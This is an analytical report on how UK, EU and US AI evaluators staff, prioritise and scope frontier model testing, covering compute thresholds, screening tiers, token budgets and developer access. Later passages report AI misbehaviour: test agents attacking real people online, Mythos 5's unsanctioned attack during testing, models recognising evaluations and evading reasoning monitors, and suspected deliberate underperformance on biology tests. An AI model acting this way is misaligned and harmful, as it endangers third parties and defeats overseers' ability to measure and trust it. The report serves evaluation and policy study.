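Money alone would not produce testers quickly. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that recent job advertisements for the EU's AI Office offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Staff pay little tax, but technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn packages worth over a million dollars. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the US centre had the same difficulty recruiting. He wants it to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

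The AI Office's rules shrink the pool further. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass a general EU recruitment test, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The latest call offers a one-year contract that can be extended to six years at most, so the office will eventually lose even the people who want to stay.

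The UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025. Security clearance can slow hiring at any government body whose testers handle classified information about weapons or cyberattacks.

Senior posts have been a problem on both sides of the Atlantic. In autumn 2025 the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

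In the US, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the centre in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The director of the centre's parent institute has been its acting head since then. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A specialist with a well-paid offer elsewhere might reasonably hesitate to join given this turnover.

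### Whether more testers would help

Transformer argues that the US centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence, and that more funding alone might not fix this. No company or federal agency has to act on its findings. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested Mythos only days before, and its results apparently had little effect on the decision. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

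The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. That evidence is ambiguous, because a body with a third of the staff would probably find fewer vulnerabilities even if it had the same standing. The Mythos decision is better evidence that authority matters, since the centre had done the testing and officials still gave it little attention. Some people quoted by ABC News think that moving the centre closer to the president could make it more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

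In May 2026 the AI Office depended on developers to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered it a cybersecurity model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic the Commission still had no access to Mythos, which the UK institute had already tested. More testers would have made little difference then. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access and fine developers that refuse, so its staff size now matters much more.

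## How do AI evaluators choose which models to test, and how deeply?

Evaluators who cannot test every model have to rank them, but they know little about what a model can do until they test it. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute a year later, had about two dozen researchers and said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities, using factors including the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. Together, these two factors work as a crude risk score, in which computing power roughly indicates the chance that a model can do something dangerous, and accessibility indicates how many people could misuse it.

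### Britain's criteria and triggers

By October 2024, the AI Security Institute was focusing on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It still used training compute to identify them, and conceded that this could miss other risky systems, such as a small model trained on data about viruses.

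The institute tested some models before release and some afterwards. It thought a more sophisticated approach would test whenever risk rose enough to matter, and gave three kinds of event that could prompt a test:

- a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release
- a developer significantly changes a released system, for instance by adding web search or letting customers train it further
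- outsiders find a better way to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards

An outside advance can make many models more dangerous at once without their developers doing anything. If someone published a much better tool for running AI agents, evaluators might want to retest every strong model already on the market. The rough estimate of 1,520 reviewer-weeks of demand a year includes no such retests, so it may be too low.

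Within each model, the institute gave priority to four areas: misuse, especially for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; the ability to act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight; and how well safeguards held up. It generally put the greatest potential harm first, but it also favoured areas where government had special expertise and where nobody else was doing the same work. It was therefore ranking areas partly by the benefit of review, because a test that repeats someone else's prevents little extra harm.

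The institute published its criteria for choosing models but kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer could therefore predict that its next big model would be tested, but would not know which questions to prepare for.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns developers that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The 2024 triggers already allowed for tests during training, but the institute's work centred on the weeks around release. If a model can do harm inside the company that is training it, a test just before release comes too late. The institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements, so it still depends on developers to tell it when a training run has produced something new.

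### What lets the EU evaluate a model

The EU's AI Office has no published ranking of models for testing. It relies on the legal grounds for testing in the AI Act, such as an alert from its scientific panel. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, and it must give reasons. An alert raises a model's priority but doesn't guarantee a test.

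Alerts could help identify models that the 10^25 threshold misses. A panel member who noticed that a modest model was unusually good at hacking could flag it even if nobody had counted its training operations.

A full evaluation is likely to come late in the process. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls a "technical compliance dialogue", according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter. If the dialogue does not resolve its concerns, the office may use its formal powers, which include demanding access to a model and, in serious cases, asking the developer to withdraw it.

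The office's first formal steps in August suggest two priorities. It asked leading developers about safety and security, which fits a ranking by risk. But its letters about missing summaries of training data suggest it also ranks by how easy a breach is to spot, since a missing summary is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

The release date also affects when developers must comply. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027, and nearly all of the models on Epoch AI's list fall into that group. The developer of a model released in June 2025 would have two more years to comply than the developer of an equally risky model released that September.

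### When developers run a full evaluation

Most companies' own rules depend on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in the comparison's original 2024 version used capability thresholds.

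A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but it has to run tests to find out whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It therefore needs a separate rule for when to test.

OpenAI uses both capability and compute thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its duties under EU and Californian law and relies on legal compute thresholds, which the older framework does not use. A small model with strong hacking skills could therefore count as dangerous under the older framework but fall outside the newer one.

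OpenAI also ties its reviews to stages of development. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would catch problems earlier but require several reviews of the same model.

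Evaluators can run fewer full evaluations by comparing new models with earlier ones. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, since revised, used short preliminary tests to decide whether a model was notably more capable than the last one comprehensively assessed. The cutoffs were a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing, and six months of accumulated improvements.

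If a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a full evaluation, the choice of baseline affects how often a developer runs one. Suppose each update raises effective compute by 50 per cent. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would never run another full evaluation, because no single update reaches the threshold. If it compared each model with the last fully tested one, the fourth update would trigger an evaluation because it has 5.1 times the effective compute of that model.

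Scheduled reviews can also catch gradual changes. OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

These rules leave the decision with the developer. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

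### Three tiers and four levels

Evaluators have to decide which models to test and how much work to put into each one. In 2024 the UK institute was piloting three tiers of testing.

| Tier | Work | Time for the tests | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days | To spot possible concerns quickly |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some probing by experts | One to two weeks | Light tests suggest a relevant advance on the previous best |
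| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, possibly trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from the standard tier |

Even the light tier takes one or two weeks once checking and reporting are included. This tier is a *screening test*, a shallow, low-effort check used to decide which targets get a full review.

Screening takes time that could go to full evaluations. Suppose an evaluator has 200 reviewer-weeks for 20 models, three of which are dangerous. A full evaluation takes 24 weeks and always reveals the danger, while a screening test takes four. Without screening, the evaluator can fully evaluate eight models, which would include an average of 1.2 dangerous ones if chosen at random. Screening all 20 takes 80 weeks and leaves time for only five full evaluations. Screening is worthwhile if those five include at least two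 of the dangerous models, but it wastes time if the test cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

The AI Security Institute called its tiers a work in progress. It did not know how often a light test would miss an ability that a deeper one would find.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from time-limited audits to continuous verification.

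| Level | What it demands of auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems in a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Examine more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
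| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, and be able to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At higher levels, auditors may need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, the company's allocation of computing power and the minutes of its safety decisions. This takes people who understand security and corporate governance as well as AI testing. An evaluator with 20 machine-learning specialists might have nobody who can judge whether a safety committee works.

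The proposal would also have auditors assess whole companies, including models that the public never sees, because testing models individually can miss risks in how a company operates. Since three companies made more than half of the models on Epoch AI's list, three company audits could replace many separate reviews of security and management, but not tests of what each new model can do.

An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring in between. An auditor who does this for one company has continuing work there, which leaves less time for others.

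The proposal defines the frontier as models no more than a year behind the best. Older models stop qualifying as better ones appear, whereas someone would have to raise a fixed compute threshold to exclude them.

### What a small computing budget hides

Depth also depends on how much computing a tester lets the model use. An AI agent works by producing text, including its reasoning and the commands it runs, and testers usually cap the amount of text, measured in tokens, to control costs. Until late 2025 the cap seldom changed the result, because many models got stuck early and wasted their remaining tokens.

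The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this has changed. The institute and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tests. Models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

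success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Within the range tested, the next b points always cost as much as all the previous ones together.

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* extended the work in mid-2026. It estimated the longest hacking task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the strongest models this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so a report based on the smaller budget would have understated their ability by a factor of seven. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget.

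A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete one simulated attack on a computer network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop an agent after the equivalent of less than two hours, close to the two-hour limit that the institute measured at that cap. That limit may therefore reflect the cap more than the models' ability. At 50 million tokens, the same rate would allow 33 hours, well above the measured 14, so the models' own limits probably mattered more there. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

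More computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. METR's results suggest that the gains may not hold for all software tasks either. An evaluator could therefore use less computing on tests of medical advice and more on tests of hacking.

Computing can be cheap. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the institute's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost around $7,800 per model, which is small compared with the testers' salaries. But in another test, which involved rebuilding software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. If every hacking run used 20 times as much computing, the total would be about $156,000 per model.

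Deep tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several teams worked on security instead, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October. Extra reviewer time would not have made the paused tests possible any sooner.

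### Many shallow tests or a few deep ones

Suppose an evaluator can use 200 million tokens per task across all models. It could test 80 models with 2.5 million tokens each, or four with 50 million each. One of the 80 can complete 14-hour hacking tasks given enough computing power, and the evaluator considers anything above ten hours dangerous.

If the evaluator runs 80 shallow tests, the dangerous model appears to manage only two-hour tasks, so the evaluator clears all 80 models. That may be worse than not testing at all, because the developer and its customers now have a reason to relax. Four deep tests would expose the dangerous model if it were among the four tested. A random selection would have only a 5 per cent chance of including it, so the evaluator needs some way of choosing which models to test deeply.

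Low-token tests can help if evaluators use them to rank models rather than to clear them. The evaluator could spend half the budget giving all 80 models 1.25 million tokens per task, then test the two highest scorers with 50 million each. If the dangerous model also does best on the low-token tests, this approach will find it.

The ranking can still be wrong, because newer models gain more from extra computing. One recent model could handle 40-minute tasks at the small budget and four-hour tasks at the large one. Suppose an older model can handle one-hour tasks at the small budget and two-hour tasks at the large one. Tests at the small budget would rank the older model higher, although the newer one can handle tasks twice as long at the large budget.

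Whether a model's score is still rising at the cap therefore matters, as well as how high it is. A score that is still rising is only a lower limit, so the evaluator has a reason to continue even if the result looks harmless. If the score has levelled off, more computing probably won't change it much. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. It also hopes to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which would make screening much more useful.

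### The models they test in practice

The UK institute's published work mostly matches its stated criteria. Up to the end of October 2026, the titles and summaries in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* name 12 language models that it tested:

| Developer | Models named |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
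| OpenAI | o1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Chinese developers | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 |

Most of these were at or near the frontier when the institute tested them, but the Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were not. On hacking tests, they performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But anyone can download them, so they fit the 2024 criterion of accessibility. The institute has also studied specialised biological models, which a rule based on general ability would miss.

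None of the 12 models is from Google, although Google is one of the three companies with the most models above the EU threshold. But the institute publishes only some of its results, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon. The government did not name all the other models under test, so outsiders cannot fully check the institute's choices against its criteria.

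Access, rather than those criteria, sometimes determines which models get tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

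A delay of that length can make a test shallower as well as later. If a developer normally gave testers three weeks before release, losing 17 days would leave four days, which is enough for some of the light tier's automated tests but not for the standard tier.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example of how access can matter more than risk. According to a letter from the institute quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic said when it released the model that no organisation outside the US had access to it. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had carried out an unsanctioned attack during the institute's testing. An update to that model would be an obvious candidate for a test under the institute's 2024 triggers, but the institute could not test it without access.

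American testers also rely on agreements with developers. The US centre signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had updated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the administration was finalising a pre-release security review that covered only closed models, which developers keep under tight control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) says it was unclear how the government would enforce the process.

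Exempting open models makes little sense if the aim is to prioritize models by risk. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Open models are at least easy to test after release. In July, British and American testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed US models. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned possible victims but could not have stopped people from using the copies they already had.

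Even an evaluator that gets a model may not get enough access to test it deeply. Outside testers often receive limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, which leaves developers room to decide how deeply outsiders can test.

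## Which lessons from audits and inspections carry over to AI evaluation?

Even with more access, AI evaluators would have only a short list of unusual targets. Britain's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 AI systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Methods that rely on large numbers of targets work badly with so few. But evaluators may be able to give every new model at least a quick check, which no inspectorate could do for every factory.

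### Risk scores without a record of harm

A statistical risk score depends on having many past results to learn from and on next year's targets resembling last year's. Unlike tax agencies, which roughly meet both conditions, AI evaluators meet neither.

Suppose 30 evaluated models have done no serious harm so far. If each had a 9.5 per cent chance of doing serious harm, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did, so evaluators could not confidently rule out a rate that high. They also could not learn which features predict harm, because they would have no harmful models to compare with the others. The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents provide a few cases, but far too few to fit a formula for predicting harm.

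Ranking models by expected harm is unreliable when the possible harms are very large. Suppose model A has a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and model B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million. Their expected harms are 20 and 1,000, so B is evaluated first. If B's chance is instead 1 in 100,000, its expected harm is 10 and A is evaluated first. Records from thirty models are too few to show which of B's two chances is right, so the order depends on a guess.

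Evaluators could avoid some of this guesswork by using capability thresholds, as most developers do, because capabilities are partly observable and measurable, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They could fully evaluate any model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever the estimated chance, and use expected harm only to rank the rest. That would flag more models and so worsen the shortage of reviewers.

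AI scores also go out of date much faster than a drug plant's inspection record. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months or so. At that rate, a new model could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best model could complete six months earlier. Models have recently improved faster than that on some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test on known flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

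### What training compute predicts

Without a record of harm, regulators have mostly used training compute as a rough risk score. The *International AI Safety Report* calls compute an unreliable proxy, but one that developers can measure easily and long before any harm occurs. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off between how well a measure predicts risk and how easy it is to obtain. For example, data on how people use a model after release may predict risk well but are hard to collect and arrive late.

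Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined what compute predicts about test scores. They used results for about 5,000 existing models on six benchmarks and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. For each benchmark they estimated a ceiling, meaning the score that only 2 per cent of models with a given amount of training compute exceed. An S-shaped curve fitted well:

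ceiling = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training operations. The other letters set where the curve starts, how high it rises, and where and how steeply it does so. At 10^24 operations, the ceiling was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard maths problems.

The researchers fitted the curve to one period's models and tested it on the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On maths the ceiling kept rising, so a fixed amount of compute produced more ability over time.

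Using compute improved predictions only moderately. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the curve's error on later models was about a fifth lower than that of a flat ceiling that ignored compute. Any one model can also fall well short of its ceiling. Among models that had only been through their initial training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. Further training can bring a low-scoring large model closer to the ceiling, so its initial shortfall matters less to an evaluator.

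Training-compute thresholds miss some dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier ability while staying under such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or let it compute for longer when it answers. The EU's threshold does not count the compute a model uses when it answers, although giving the strongest models more of it during tests raised their measured hacking ability sevenfold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that training compute does not reflect how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

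Lowering the threshold would catch some of these models, but limits tight enough to block harmful campaigns would also disrupt a lot of harmless work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needed for such campaigns with what ordinary researchers and businesses use. The computing used in a single biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

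*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using compute to set a model's minimum risk tier. A large training run would put a model in a high tier, but a model with a small one could still be placed there if tests showed dangerous abilities. *The California Report* similarly concludes that compute may work best as a cheap initial filter. Both uses fit the evidence from Zhang and colleagues, since a ceiling gives a reason to examine a model but no assurance about the models below it.

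### Cheap benchmarks and earlier models

Benchmarks describe the model itself, and scores on a few of them can be used to estimate scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with no score for more than three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the variation. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other known scores with a median error of about four points.

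A tougher test covered 27 newly released models, each predicted from a table that predated its release. With five scores from each new model, the median error was 4.8 points. In a separate check, the method put 92 per cent of pairs of models in the right order, allowing a five-point margin. This is encouraging because a screening test mainly needs to get the order right.

But the scores in the table come mostly from maths, coding, general knowledge and tasks for AI agents. A small model trained on data about viruses could do badly on all five benchmarks and still be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' results also predict benchmark scores, not harm. Both studies support using inexpensive measures to find capable models, which evaluators must then test for dangerous abilities.

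The test set-up can also affect a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with special software around it and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An evaluator who compared one model's score from the first set-up with another's from the second would learn little about which model is better.

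One developer's safety policy uses a quick benchmark to decide which models need full testing. If a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the developer commits to running a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing the model or developing it much further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the rule for its use of numbers and its comparison with public models. The rule is easy to check, but as models improve, a fixed cutoff will eventually flag nearly all of them and no longer help anyone choose which to test fully.

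Using results from a model's predecessor requires no extra testing, but how well they predict the new model's results depends on the area. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of virology knowledge, but 22 points higher on the Chrome test. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 50.5 per cent on the Chrome test, well above the previous flagship. Evaluators who gave full evaluations only to flagships would have skipped Sol.

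### Ranking by benefit when models share a base

An organisation can rank targets by benefit only if it can estimate how much harm each review would prevent. OSHA's lottery made this possible only because it covered thousands of workplaces. Suppose an evaluator randomly chose 10 of 20 models to review, and about half of the models in each group later caused an incident. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the evaluator could detect only a very large effect.

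Evaluators can still sort models into rough groups by what someone could do with the findings. A review is worth more while the developer can still change the model, especially before an open model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a review that came early enough for changes. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. It had found that a version without the outer safety filters refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November.

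The same review shows how much testing one model can reveal about others. SecureBio tested variants of a single underlying model with different safeguards. Four of them scored between about 59 and 62 per cent on the virology test, so testing any one would have given a good estimate of the others' scores. Their refusal rates, however, ranged from zero to 100 per cent. An evaluator could therefore measure ability once for each underlying model but would have to check safeguards in every configuration. Previous models had refused every request of this kind with the filters off, so an evaluator relying on those results would have missed the low refusal rates.

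Reviewing a widely used base model helps evaluators assess every model built on it, whereas inspecting one bakery reveals little about the next. Because the benefit of a review is summed over all those models, base models with many others built on them take priority over equally risky models with none, as long as nobody has trained the later models much further.

### Twenty releases and 60 reviewer-weeks

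A lottery suits flagged targets with nearly equal risk scores, but a few AI models could do far more damage than the rest. If evaluators drew six of 20 models at random, they would miss the most dangerous one 70 per cent of the time. A lottery is still useful for breaking ties, or for deciding who goes first when several developers lobby for the same week.

The following numbers are an illustration. An evaluator has 60 reviewer-weeks for 20 releases. A screening test takes half a week and a full evaluation takes ten. Without screening, the evaluator can do six full evaluations. Screening all 20 takes ten weeks and leaves time for five:

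(60 − 20 × 0.5) / 10 = 5.

To break even, screening must make the five evaluations it leaves time for at least 20 per cent more valuable, on average, than the six that could be done without it. Even one screening test leaves only 59.5 weeks, which is too short for six full evaluations, so an evaluator that screens any models should screen all 20.

How hard the 20 per cent bar is to clear depends on what the evaluator already knows. Suppose four of the 20 are dangerous. Six evaluations chosen at random would include 1.2 of them on average, and a mediocre screen could beat that. But if the evaluator can already find three of the four from training compute and predecessors' results, screening helps only if the five evaluations include all four. The time screening takes also matters. If each screening test took a week and a half, screening everything would leave time for only three full evaluations,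 and each would have to be twice as valuable as one chosen without screening.

The evaluator may also want to check the models that scored low. The IRS can keep the random share of its audits small because it does so many. With only five full evaluations, the smallest possible random share is one in five. If the evaluator chooses four models by score and draws the fifth at random from the other 16, each of those 16 has a 6.25 per cent chance of being picked.

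Randomly drawing one of the 16 low-ranked models for full evaluation gives little protection against a particular dangerous one, since the draw would miss it 15 times out of 16. The evaluator also couldn't learn much by weighting the result, because one finding would count as 16. The draw is more useful for finding out how often the screen misses something, which the AI Security Institute did not know about its own light tests. If a screen wrongly cleared a fifth of the models it ranked low, four random full evaluations would have a 59 per cent chance of exposing at least one mistake. At one draw a quarter, those four evaluations would take a year, and the evaluator may need a new screen by then.

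The 60 weeks could cover more releases if some share a base model. Suppose the 20 releases come from eight base models, with 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 releases each. The evaluator could fully evaluate the first five bases in 50 weeks and learn about 17 releases. It could then spend the remaining ten weeks checking the safeguards on all 20, at half a week each. It would learn little about what the other three releases can do, so it should first use compute and public benchmarks to see whether any of them looks alarming.

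### Deterring developers and testing models that notice

For deterrence to work, targets must know roughly how likely a review is, care about the penalty and be able to change their behaviour. Large AI developers meet these conditions better than most employers on OSHA's secret lists did, because they are few, have lawyers and deal with the same evaluators repeatedly.

The penalty may be too small to deter developers, because skipping a safety measure can be very profitable. Suppose a developer gains 100 by skipping one and the fine is 50. By the earlier formula, the chance of being caught would have to reach 100/150, or 67 per cent. Evaluating six of 20 releases at random gives at most a 30 per cent chance, so the fine would have to be at least 233. An evaluator could instead review at least one release from every developer, without saying which, and then examine all the releases of any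 developer it catches.

Deterrence also depends on reviewers seeing normal behaviour. A factory's machines do not detect an inspector, but AI models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

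GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Apollo Research figures that Forkast reported. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, the figure was about 13 per cent, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The evaluators used different tests, so the figures do not measure a trend. Both count only awareness that evaluators could detect.

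Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases, though it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so for those behaviours at least, a recognised test could help rank models even when its scores were too high or too low.

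A model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous ability would be harder to handle. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in biology, partly because outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Their disagreement is weak evidence, since different tests often produce different results. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could underperform strategically when told to, but saw no evidence that they did so unprompted.

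If this happens, it will make the ranking less accurate where accuracy matters most, because the most capable models are probably also the best at noticing tests. More random full evaluations would not help much if the model recognised those too. Training compute is useful here because a model cannot lower it. A model that does much worse on dangerous-capability tests than its compute, general benchmark scores and predecessor would suggest deserves a closer look. The gap may have an innocent explanation, as with the large base models that scored below smaller ones.

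Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for instance by having a model continue real conversations from which the developer has removed identifying details. But OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise notes that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

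### Making every release wait

Some of these problems would disappear if every frontier model had to pass a full evaluation before release, however long the queue. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar but shallower, a baseline audit for all frontier AI. There are so few models, and the possible harms are so large, that rationing reviews saves little money compared with the damage one missed model could do. Developers would have no ranking to manipulate, and because the queue would delay their own releases, they would have a reason to prepare evidence early and support bigger budgets for reviewers.

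The delays could be long. Suppose the 60 reviewer-weeks in the illustration come from five people working for 12 weeks, and a full evaluation takes five people two weeks. If all 20 models were ready on the first day, the waits would be as follows.

| Reviewers | Last model released after | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 20 | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 50 | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

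If another 20 models arrived every 12 weeks, five reviewers would fall another 14 models behind each time. Twenty reviewers could keep up. Fifty would cut the waits further, but would have no evaluations to do two-thirds of the time.

Delaying a model's release delays its benefits to the public. On a set of everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra at about one-seventh of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A 21-week delay would have kept users on the more expensive model until the following spring. Better hacking models also help defenders find flaws, so a delay can leave software vulnerable for longer. If the rule did not bind developers of open models elsewhere, 21 weeks would be enough for some of them to catch up, since the best Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind on hacking tests.

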